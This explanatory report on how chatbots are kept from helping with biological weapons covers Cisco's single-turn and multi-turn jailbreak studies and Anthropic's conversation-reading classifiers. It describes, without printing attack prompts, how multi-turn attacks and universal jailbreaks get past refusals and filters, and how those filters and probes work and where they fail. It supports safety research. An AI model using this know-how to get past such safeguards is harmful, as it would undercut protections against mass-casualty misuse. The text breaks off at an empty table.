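# Multi-turn conversational attacks in Cisco's July 2026 chatbot biosecurity study

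## How chatbots are kept from helping with biological weapons

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text after training on enormous quantities of it. That text includes a great deal of biology, and the companies add safeguards meant to stop anyone from using the models to develop a biological weapon. Researchers test these safeguards by trying to get past them. In a single-turn test, they send one prompt and judge one reply. In a multi-turn attack, they seek the prohibited help over several exchanges and adapt to each reply. News outlets reported in July 2026 that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had used multi-turn attacks to get past the biological-weapons safeguards of all three chatbots within five exchanges.

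Developers treat biology as a special case. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that every safety framework published by a leading AI developer by July of that year mentioned biological risk. It gives two reasons for the concern. The first is that a virus, unlike most weapons, can spread far beyond its first target. The second is that laboratory supplies and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get, so a lack of know-how is now a larger part of what hinders attackers. Anthropic described the risk as low in probability but very high in impact. Developers fear uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from AI compared with other sources such as the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, rates all three of the company's new models "High" for biological and chemical risk, its label for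 models that could give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat.

Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon also serves medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Developers can remove some dangerous material from the training data. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by the industry's own safety body, says that this is hard to do thoroughly without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology, and that a model may piece together a dangerous capability from harmless material. Much of the protection therefore has to act on users' requests and the model's answers.

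### What the model receives at each turn

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Working with messages*, describes the company's interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the full history with every request. In the guide's example, the first request contains a two-word greeting and comes to 12 tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text). The second contains that greeting, Claude's one-word answer and a new question, and comes to 30. OpenAI can store the history on its own servers, but its guide *Conversation state* explains that the company still bills the earlier turns as input each time.

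When the model writes its fifth reply, the four earlier turns are part of its input. A safeguard that runs as a separate program receives those turns only if the developer passes them on. A per-message safeguard assesses each message on its own, while a conversation-level safeguard assesses a message or reply together with the earlier turns. The difference matters little when somebody asks outright for a weapon, but a great deal when the purpose emerges only from several messages taken together. OpenAI builds such conversations to test how its models handle self-harm and violence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the flagship model it released in September, notes that typically no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent.

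### From refusal to account review

Refusal is the model's own trained behaviour of declining a request. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually instil it by fine-tuning the model to imitate examples of good answers and good refusals, using human preferences between different answers as a reward signal, and training the model against prompts that people or programs have written to trick it. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that the model should refuse explicitly harmful requests. On topics with both good and bad uses, it should explain in general terms but leave out the step-by-step detail and troubleshooting that a novice would need. The model receives the whole conversation, so it can in principle take all of it into account when deciding whether to refuse.

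Refusal is much weaker against people who set out to defeat it. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship in July 2026, scored 0.943 out of 1 for safe answers to severe biology requests in a mixed set of synthetic, real and red-team examples (red-teamers are testers who play the attacker). On a separate set of adversarial prompts in a severe biology category, it refused only 10.3 per cent. OpenAI cautions that attacker models wrote those prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models, so the low figure doesn't indicate how often the model fails in everyday use. But it shows that good scores on a broad mix of requests are poor evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. GPT-6 Astra, after new robustness training, refused 98.2 per cent of the same prompts.

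The next layers are outside the model. A safety filter, or classifier, is a separate program that checks messages or replies and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It is often a smaller language model that estimates the probability that the text is harmful, and the developer sets the score at which text is blocked. A filter on incoming messages checks the newest message, either alone or with the conversation history, depending on what the developer feeds it. It cannot take into account the reply, which the model has not yet written.

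A filter that reads only replies has the opposite limitation, because it checks the answer without the question. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a system at Anthropic that paired an input-only filter with an output-only one. With every token, the output filter updated its prediction of whether the complete reply would be harmful, and it could stop the reply mid-sentence. The researchers relied on the input filter to catch attempts to get around the output filter. A year later, Anthropic turned to filters that read a reply together with the conversation.

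OpenAI uses two programs in sequence. A fast classifier checks whether the content involves biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model classifies the reply using a catalogue of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. OpenAI writes that this system "scans messages in the conversation", which could mean that it checks each message separately or the conversation as a whole. For higher-risk uses, the company adds a filter that monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check has determined whether it is harmful.

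When the biology filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, instead of refusing it outright. At launch, almost all biology queries to Fable 5 were blocked in this way, and Anthropic knew that many of the people affected would be asking about something innocent. A block or refusal that stops a legitimate request is called a false refusal, and setting a filter to catch more leads to more of them. The Frontier Model Forum names false refusals as one of two main limits of filters. The other is that a filter can miss a harmful purpose when each message looks harmless by itself.

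Account review is the broadest safeguard because it examines a user's history across conversations. The Frontier Model Forum describes it as a way to find people who systematically gather weapons-related information, even if no single prompt triggers a filter. OpenAI sends accounts that exceed a risk threshold to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The company may then restrict, suspend or ban the account, and has said it may notify the police in egregious cases. It is difficult to distinguish a pattern of abuse from a virologist's ordinary work without intruding on every user's privacy. A user may also get the answers before a reviewer looks at the account.

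In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's safety lead, Johannes Heidecke, said that catching 99 per cent of harmful uses would not be enough. He said the company needed "near perfection", with human monitors quick enough to step in where automated detection failed. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI is less concerned about a single reply getting past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting across many steps. It relies on refusals, blocks and bans together to create "meaningful friction". The two positions are compatible if near perfection is the standard for the combined safeguards. Their combined strength depends on the layers being independent, so OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters to make it less likely that a trick that defeats one will defeat the other. *Risky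 Business*, an outside assessment from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, also lists a rapid-response effort to fix weaknesses after somebody has found them.

### Developer interface and finished product

Most people use a model through a finished product such as the ChatGPT app or the claude.ai website. Programmers use the same model through a developer interface, usually called an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive text back. A finished product comes with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's first message, and it may have its own filters. Cisco uses "base model behaviour" to mean how a model answers through the developer interface, without a finished product's filters and instructions.

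The instructions in a system prompt can make a large difference on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, reports a test using harmful single-turn requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. Through the developer interface with no system prompt, 94.67 per cent of replies were harmless, compared with 99.53 per cent with the claude.ai system prompt. The share of harmful replies therefore fell from about 5.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, roughly an elevenfold drop. False refusals rose only slightly, from zero to 0.34 per cent of benign requests. Anthropic's real-time production safeguards were off in both runs, so the difference reflects the system prompt and not the filters. These results are not specific to biology.

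OpenAI also runs biology filters on its developer interface. It switched them off for the tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* so that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, could probe the model more deeply. Filter coverage has varied from model to model. In September 2025 Anthropic applied its real-time filters only to the Claude Opus 4 family, the models for which it could not rule out serious uplift, but it monitored activity on all its models for signs of misuse.

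Account review also depends on how a person reaches the model. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models may have thousands of users behind one account. OpenAI lets these businesses label their requests with an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Without that identifier, a suspicious series of requests is harder to trace to the person who sent them.

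### Who counts a success

Testers usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts counted as obtaining forbidden output. Suppose a tester holds 5 conversations about each of 8 forbidden requests, 40 in all, and a judge finds forbidden output in 10 of them. The attack success rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. If those 10 conversations cover 6 of the 8 requests, a tester who counts a request as a success for the attacker when any attempt at it works would report 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent, from the same transcripts. OpenAI uses a strict rule of this sort in its own multi-turn tests. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of a fixed number of attempts, so the test gets harder as that number rises.

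Large tests often use another language model with a marking scheme to judge whether output is forbidden. Sharma and colleagues had a model list the phrases and topics that a harmful answer would contain, and an automated grader gave points for each match. This grading is fast and consistent, but a match shows only that the expected content is present, and the instructions around it may still be wrong. Anthropic also automates the attacker. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, an older Claude model plays that user throughout a conversation, and the company grades the result against criteria specific to the risk area. Because the criteria differ, Anthropic warns readers not to compare scores across areas.

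Developers also differ in how strictly they grade replies. Anthropic grades its single-turn tests conservatively, and found that many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged the user but still gave away procedural detail. OpenAI scores multi-turn replies by whether they could meaningfully facilitate the harm. The same transcript could easily count as a successful attack under Anthropic's rule but not under OpenAI's.

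Human judges also have difficulty recognizing dangerous answers, especially in biology. OpenAI reported in 2025 that most people skilled at breaking safeguards lack the expertise to tell whether an answer about biology is dangerous, while most biologists have little experience of breaking safeguards. For its most sophisticated tests, OpenAI has people from both groups work together.

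## Up to November 2025: tests with single prompts, and Cisco's first tests with conversations

Until late 2025, the best-known public tests of chatbot safety used single prompts. Two of them, HarmBench and AILuminate, became standard references, and Cisco later presented its own measurements as addressing their shortcomings.

### How the standard tests worked

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, based at the Center for AI Safety, several universities and Microsoft, published *HarmBench* in February 2024 because they wanted test results that people could compare. They found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Even the length of reply that testers allowed could change the attack success rate by up to 30 per cent. They fixed that length at 512 tokens and published a common list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 involving images. One of the list's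 seven subject categories covered chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

An attack method in HarmBench produces a set of prompts meant to elicit a given behaviour. The model answers each prompt once, always choosing the most likely next token so that a second run gives the same answer. A classifier then checks whether the answer exhibits the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on difficult cases, such as a reply that begins with a refusal but then helps anyway, and many classifiers from earlier papers did badly. The researchers also ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence worked well in every case, and larger models were no more resistant to attack than smaller ones.

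MLCommons, an industry association, built AILuminate for companies, policymakers and researchers. The test has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, one of which, indiscriminate weapons, includes biological weapons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Developers can practise on half of the prompts, while MLCommons keeps the other half secret so that nobody can tune a model to pass. A panel of language models judges the replies. The tested system's grade, from Poor to Excellent, depends mostly on how its share of bad replies compares with that of a reference system.

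In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) give a larger figure for AILuminate, over 43,000 prompts. They may have taken the number from a trial version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which they cite alongside the finished one.

AILuminate's prompts imitate users who ask outright for something harmful and users who know a little about safeguards and offer a pretext. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that neither represents an expert attacker who reads each reply and adjusts the next message. They left multi-turn conversations to future versions of the benchmark.

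There were good practical reasons for this. Ghosh and colleagues considered human judgments the most accurate, but too slow for tests of this size and hard to reproduce. A single prompt and reply suit an automated judge well. They also take less work than a conversation, which requires the tester to write new messages as it goes.

A fixed list of prompts also tests every model on the same questions. In a multi-turn attack, the second message depends on the first reply, so two models soon face different questions. If one model does worse, the attacker may just have been luckier with it. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) still preferred controlled, single-turn tests with no stored history, on the grounds that their results are easier to interpret.

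Neither benchmark seems to have added conversations since. Conley and Chang still described HarmBench as exclusively single-turn in May 2026, and MLCommons lists its AILuminate safety test as supporting "only single turn conversations". MLCommons has added a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October, also leaves out multi-turn attacks. Other researchers have used HarmBench's requests in conversations. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet*, human attackers succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time against defences that failed less than 10 per cent of the time under automated single-turn attacks.

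Single-turn tests can still expose serious weaknesses. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, by making the same requests first plainly and then in disguised forms. The share of unsafe replies to requests about indiscriminate weapons rose from 3.65 per cent to 17.85 per cent, one of the largest increases of any category.

Those percentages depend on an unreliable judge. On a sample that people had also marked, the automated judge passed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe replies and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. The second error rate can't apply to the full test, where the reported unsafe rate under attack was 18.65 per cent. If the judge had wrongly flagged 37.9 per cent of safe replies there, the overall rate would have been at least that high. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, but consider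 the judge stable enough to rank models.

### Safety scores and general capability

A model may also score better on a safety test just because it is more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighting the tests to spread the models' scores as widely as possible. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking for capability with their rankings on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and minus 100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

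Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 81.2 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher score on such a benchmark as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

This objection largely does not apply to HarmBench. Ren and colleagues ran three kinds of jailbreak on its requests and found correlations between capability and resistance of minus 28.4 to minus 42.8 per cent, so more capable models tended to resist somewhat less well. Conley and Chang, who cite the paper when arguing against relying on single-turn scores, also note that dynamic tests of resistance to attack correlate little with capability. Ren and colleagues have no result for the finished version of AILuminate, which appeared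 after their study.

Their finding on biology is more worrying for developers. One test of hazardous biosecurity knowledge rates a model as safer if it knows less, and scores on it had a correlation of minus 87.5 per cent with capability. More capable models knew much more of the material. A new model could therefore refuse as often as its predecessor and still reveal more when it failed to refuse.

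### Cisco's comparison of single prompts and conversations

Cisco published a comparison of single-prompt tests and conversation tests on 5 November 2025 (IT Brew, *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks*, 2025). In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight open-weight models with AI Validation, an automated testing tool that Cisco sells as part of its AI Defense product.

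For the single-turn tests, Cisco drew 1,024 prompts at random from its private database, balanced across types of threat and attack, and sent them to each model with no follow-up. For the conversations, it wrote 96 harmful aims and paired each with five general approaches. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attacker's messages, adapting them to the replies over an average of five to ten turns. Cisco counted a conversation as a success if it achieved the harmful aim.

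The attack success rates were as follows. The last column divides the multi-turn rate by the single-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
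| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

Chang and colleagues describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, but their figures range from about 1.7-fold to 8.5-fold. Every model did worse in conversation, most of them by a wide margin. The ranking also changed, so single-turn results alone were a poor basis for choosing a model. Phi-4 and GPT-OSS-20b tied for the best single-turn result, but Phi-4 failed much more often in conversation. Gemma was among the weaker models on single prompts but the strongest in conversation.

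The number of conversations behind these rates is unclear. The report gives a total of 499 "across all models", which would be about 62 per model and 12 for each approach. But it also gives a success rate of 94.78 per cent for one approach against Mistral Large-2. Twelve conversations can't produce that figure, since 11 successes make 91.7 per cent and 12 make 100. Either each model had far more conversations than the total suggests, or the rates count something smaller than a whole conversation. If there were only 62 per model, a rate near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The gap between Mistral and Gemma would still be too large to put down to chance, but the order of the three models between 79 and 88 per cent could be due to chance.

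It is also hard to tell how much of the increase came from conversation itself. The two parts of the study used different sets of requests, and a conversation gives the attacker several chances instead of one. If each turn were an independent attempt with the average single-turn success rate of 13.11 per cent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.1311)ⁿ, or about 50 per cent for five attempts and 75 per cent for ten. The actual multi-turn average, 64.21 per cent, falls between the two.

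Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again, so this calculation probably overstates what repetition alone would achieve. It also fits some models poorly, since Qwen's rate was higher than even ten independent attempts would predict, and Gemma's was far lower than five would predict. But persistence alone could still account for a good part of the difference. Chang and colleagues recognized that repeating a prompt could raise the success rate, and proposed sending the same single prompts three or five times in future work. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier study, tested its attacks in both formats and found much closer averages, 21.0 per cent for single prompts and 24.1 per cent for conversations.

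GPT-3.5 Turbo both conducted and scored the conversations. Chang and colleagues argued that this made the assessment objective and consistent. Using one model did make it consistent, but a model that misunderstands what counts as harmful may make the same mistake in both roles. Mazeika and colleagues had warned in 2024 about a similar problem, in which researchers tune an attack to a scoring method and then measure its success with the same method. Cisco did not report checking the scores against human judgement, and acknowledged in a disclaimer that there could be false positives and false negatives. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an old model by November 2025, so a stronger attacker might well have done better.

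Chang and colleagues inferred from the companies' technical reports that the models differed because their developers had different priorities. Meta had written that developers who use Llama are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case", and Mistral had acknowledged that Large-2 came without any moderation mechanisms. Both models did much worse in conversations than with single prompts. Google had emphasized "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma, which had the smallest gap between the two kinds of test.

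The inference is plausible, but eight models are too few to test it, and they differ in much more than their makers' priorities. Gemma-3-1B has about one billion parameters, against 20 billion for GPT-OSS-20b and 70 billion for Llama. A very small model may look safe only because it can't follow a long exchange or produce what the attacker wants. Gemma's mediocre single-turn result also fits poorly with the idea that Google had simply trained it to be safer. Chang and colleagues left the effect of size to further research. In MLCommons's single-turn tests, Maple and colleagues found that the three smaller models deteriorated more under attack than the five larger ones, which is tentative evidence in the other direction but doesn't settle the question.

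Cisco has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells the kind of outside filters and monitoring that the report recommends. According to the report's disclaimer, the findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". This is a reason for other groups to repeat the measurements, particularly as the single-turn prompts came from a private database.

The results are also weak evidence about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as finished products. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters or account review, so Cisco was mainly measuring the model's own refusals. OpenAI made GPT-OSS-20b, but an attacker who runs it on a private computer doesn't face the safeguards that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT. Cisco could not tell from the November study how many of the successful conversations a filter would have stopped.

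The study's harmful aims ranged from stealing data to spreading misinformation, and its analysis concentrated on manipulation, misinformation and malicious code rather than biological weapons. Developers have added the most protection around biology, so a model's average result across all these threats is a poor guide to how it would respond to a request for help with a pathogen. Cisco later included biological weapons among the multi-turn categories on its public leaderboard, and in May 2026 it published measurements of closed models.

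## January 2026: filters that read a reply together with the conversation

Unlike the open-weight models in Cisco's November 2025 study, Anthropic's main Claude models run behind filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, for the most dangerous subjects. The original version paired an input filter with an output filter, and Anthropic published its successor in January 2026.

### The 2025 design

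Training a filter takes large numbers of labelled examples, and Sharma and colleagues had language models write them. They started from a "constitution", a list of rules for which subjects the filter should block and which it should allow. One version, for instance, allowed explanations of high-school chemistry and blocked advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests on all the listed subjects, with harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals.

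The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They then trained language models to distinguish the harmful examples from the harmless ones. To cover a new danger, they could edit the rules and generate new examples. Including permitted subjects in the list made the filters over 40 per cent more robust, probably because the filters learned the boundary between permitted and forbidden subjects more precisely.

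The input filter had instructions to judge every turn of the dialogue so far, including the chatbot's earlier replies, while the output filter received only the new reply. This meant the input filter was already a conversation-level safeguard and the output filter was a per-message one. Reading the reply alone greatly reduced the amount of text the output filter had to process. In 1,000 exchanges that the researchers sampled from Claude.ai, the text going into the model averaged about 19,300 tokens and the reply about 600.

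In a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, 14 per cent got past Claude's own refusals. Adding the input filter cut that to 2 per cent, and using both filters cut it to 0.5 per cent.

The researchers worried most about universal attacks, in which a single approach gets detailed answers to most questions in a dangerous field. They reasoned that a novice would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't check whether the answers were right. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype. None found an approach that got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it impractical as a product.

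A later version, for chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs. The filters blocked chemistry questions more often, including 3.4 per cent of ordinary users' chemistry queries on top of those that Claude itself refused, and about 26 per cent of the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science test.

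Anthropic let the public attack a system of this type for a week in February 2025. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the 339 people who got past at least one of the test's eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt. Four of them got past all eight, one with an approach that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic began using the filters regularly in May, with Claude Opus 4. At first they covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

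### The gap between request and reply

In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), led this time by Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, Sharma and colleagues reported that further testing had found two classes of attack that could evade the filters. Broadly, these attacks worked because a request or a reply could look harmless when read apart from the rest of the exchange.

The attacks also tended to make the model less capable. On the graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The researchers did not find this reassuring, because the difference between the two attacks suggested that attackers could probably develop methods that reduced accuracy less.

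To fix this, they replaced both filters with one, which they called an exchange classifier. It checks each message before the model replies, as the old input filter did. If the message passes, the model starts writing, and the classifier checks the new text in small batches as it appears. Each check covers the conversation and the reply so far, and a high score stops the reply, as in the old design. Rereading a long conversation for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system stores its work on the earlier text and processes only what is new.

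The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers found that their existing input filter worked well when they also gave it the reply.

### One universal attack after 100 hours

Anthropic compared the designs through its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. An automated grader checked whether each answer contained at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

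The testers found one universal attack on the exchange classifier after 100 hours of work. They found four against the older two-filter system, after an average of 27 hours each. These times are the testers' own estimates.

Testers found four universal attacks on the old system and one on the exchange classifier, but they sent the old system far more queries (695,000, compared with 226,000). The rate was one universal attack per 174,000 queries for the old system and one per 226,000 for the new, a much smaller gap than four to one. The time needed rose a good deal, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack.

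Sharma and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a broader measure, the rate of serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries. They counted any attack that answered more than five of the eight questions as a serious vulnerability. The old system had 13, or 0.0187 per thousand queries, and the exchange classifier had two, or 0.0089 per thousand, a drop of slightly more than half. But two is a very small number, and if every query to either system had the same small chance of producing a serious vulnerability, a result at least this favourable to the new system would occur about one time in four.

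The two systems also protected different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old one and Claude Opus 4 in the new one. Sharma and colleagues doubted that this mattered much, because earlier work had shown that robustness depended mainly on the filters. The difference in filter size could matter more. The old output filter was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and the 2025 tests had found that larger filters caught more attacks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from using a larger filter, not from letting it read the conversation.

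### Making the filter cheap enough to use

The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the two filters it replaced. The researchers first reduced this by screening in two stages. A model about a third the size of the main filter checked every exchange and passed on roughly 10 per cent of them. It could be over-cautious, because a false alarm led only to a second check. The new arrangement needed 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier, although updating the main filter alone accounted for a threefold saving.

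The next step was to replace the small screening model with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally as it writes. For each token, the probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score, *z*, which it converts into a probability of harm with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−*z*). In the researchers' example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate filter needs about 8 billion. Claude uses the whole conversation to write a reply, so the probe's score can also reflect earlier turns.

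Training the probe raised a problem that also arises when people judge conversations. A dangerous exchange may begin exactly like an innocent one, but each training example has just one label for the whole exchange. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as half-dangerous. The researchers therefore gave more weight to errors at points in the exchange where the probe's score, *z*, was higher. The weight was proportional to e^*z*, so a point with a score of 3 counted about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2.

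This lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, then raise the score once the danger appears. But a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not be enough to flag a reply.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5 per cent of them to a separate filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the filter 0.45. The combination did better in tests than either alone, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

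The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the old pair of filters, and the refusal rate is the share of all real queries that the system would block.

| System | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Queries by testers | Refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
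| Two-stage screening | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had eight serious attacks in about 993,000 queries. By the same calculation as before, a result this good would occur by chance less than one time in twenty, so the evidence for a real improvement is stronger than the first comparison suggests. Testers also had more help in the last two rounds, when Anthropic gave them practice questions with marking schemes and raised the top reward to $35,000. But Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions at the same time, so the rounds are not strictly comparable.

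Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal attack on either of the last two systems. Expert testers outside the programme found some against the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. With so small an increase, saving computing is no longer a good reason for a developer to judge replies in isolation. But the method's efficiency depends on access to the model's internal workings, so a company that sells filters for other developers' closed models could not use it.

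### How often the filters block harmless requests

The final system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which it scored real traffic without acting on it. Even if every flagged query was innocent, false refusals could not have exceeded that rate.

Anthropic described this as an 87 per cent drop from the original system, based on the 0.38 per cent figure in the 2025 paper. The two-filter system in the table refused 0.073 per cent of queries, so the drop from that system was about a third. The final system refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it.

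An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to what a biologist would experience, since most people ask Claude about other things. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did, but they did not give a refusal rate for biology.

The rate also depends on how cautious the developer chooses to be, so the low rate from December 2025 was partly a choice. When Claude Fable 5 launched, for example, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology queries to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the filters deliberately block, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

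### What the filters covered

A leading developer had thus identified judging replies in isolation as a weakness in this field six months before the July 2026 reports about Cisco's biological-weapons tests. It had also built an alternative and shown that it was affordable.

The results are less informative about multi-turn attacks. Anthropic closed the gap between a request and its reply, but the old input filter could already read the earlier turns. Testers in 2025 had tried many approaches, including gradual escalation over several turns. But the 2026 comparison does not separate attacks by number of turns, so it can't show how much the new design helped against multi-turn attacks.

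Anthropic also set out to stop universal attacks, which obtain more than a single forbidden answer. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and acknowledges that protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough. A short conversation that obtains one prohibited answer would count as a successful attack in many tests, but not as a universal one.

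The filters also did not protect every Claude model. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report listed them for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and older models did not have them, because Anthropic thought those models could add little to the risk. A tester who got a dangerous answer from "Claude" might therefore have faced the filters or only the model's own refusals, depending on which Claude model it was.

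Anthropic also allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the filters for its staff, and exempted a few hundred users elsewhere. It was willing to serve US government users with security clearances without the filters too. For everyone else, it regularly sent identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms to check that the filters worked the same way on all three.

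Anthropic also reported that fixing the attacks testers disclosed privately had taken longer than it had hoped. It had planned a backstop in which more powerful classifiers would look for successful attacks afterwards, but gave this lower priority because the results had not been useful enough. It therefore relied more on the real-time filters.

A larger gap became public in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging.

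Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the messages for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap affected contractors, not the public, so it doesn't explain what Cisco found. But it was open the whole time Anthropic was testing and publishing the new design, and Anthropic had missed it in its February risk report. The company raised that report's risk rating from "very low" to "low" and wrote that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

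## May 2026: Cisco's measurements on fifteen closed models

Cisco's first comparison of single prompts and conversations covered only open-weight models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on closed models, which are available only through the developer's service or a cloud provider. *Proprietary Problems*, which Conley and Chang published on 27 May 2026, made the same kind of comparison for 15 closed models: five from Anthropic, four from OpenAI, three from Amazon, two from xAI and one from Google. The two xAI entries were Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning mode on and off. In reasoning mode, a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

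Cisco sent each model 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. It also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model.

### Success rates with single prompts and in conversation

The table gives eight of the 15 results. The single-turn rate for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026), and the single-turn rate for Nova 2 Lite comes from a Cisco blog post.

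| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
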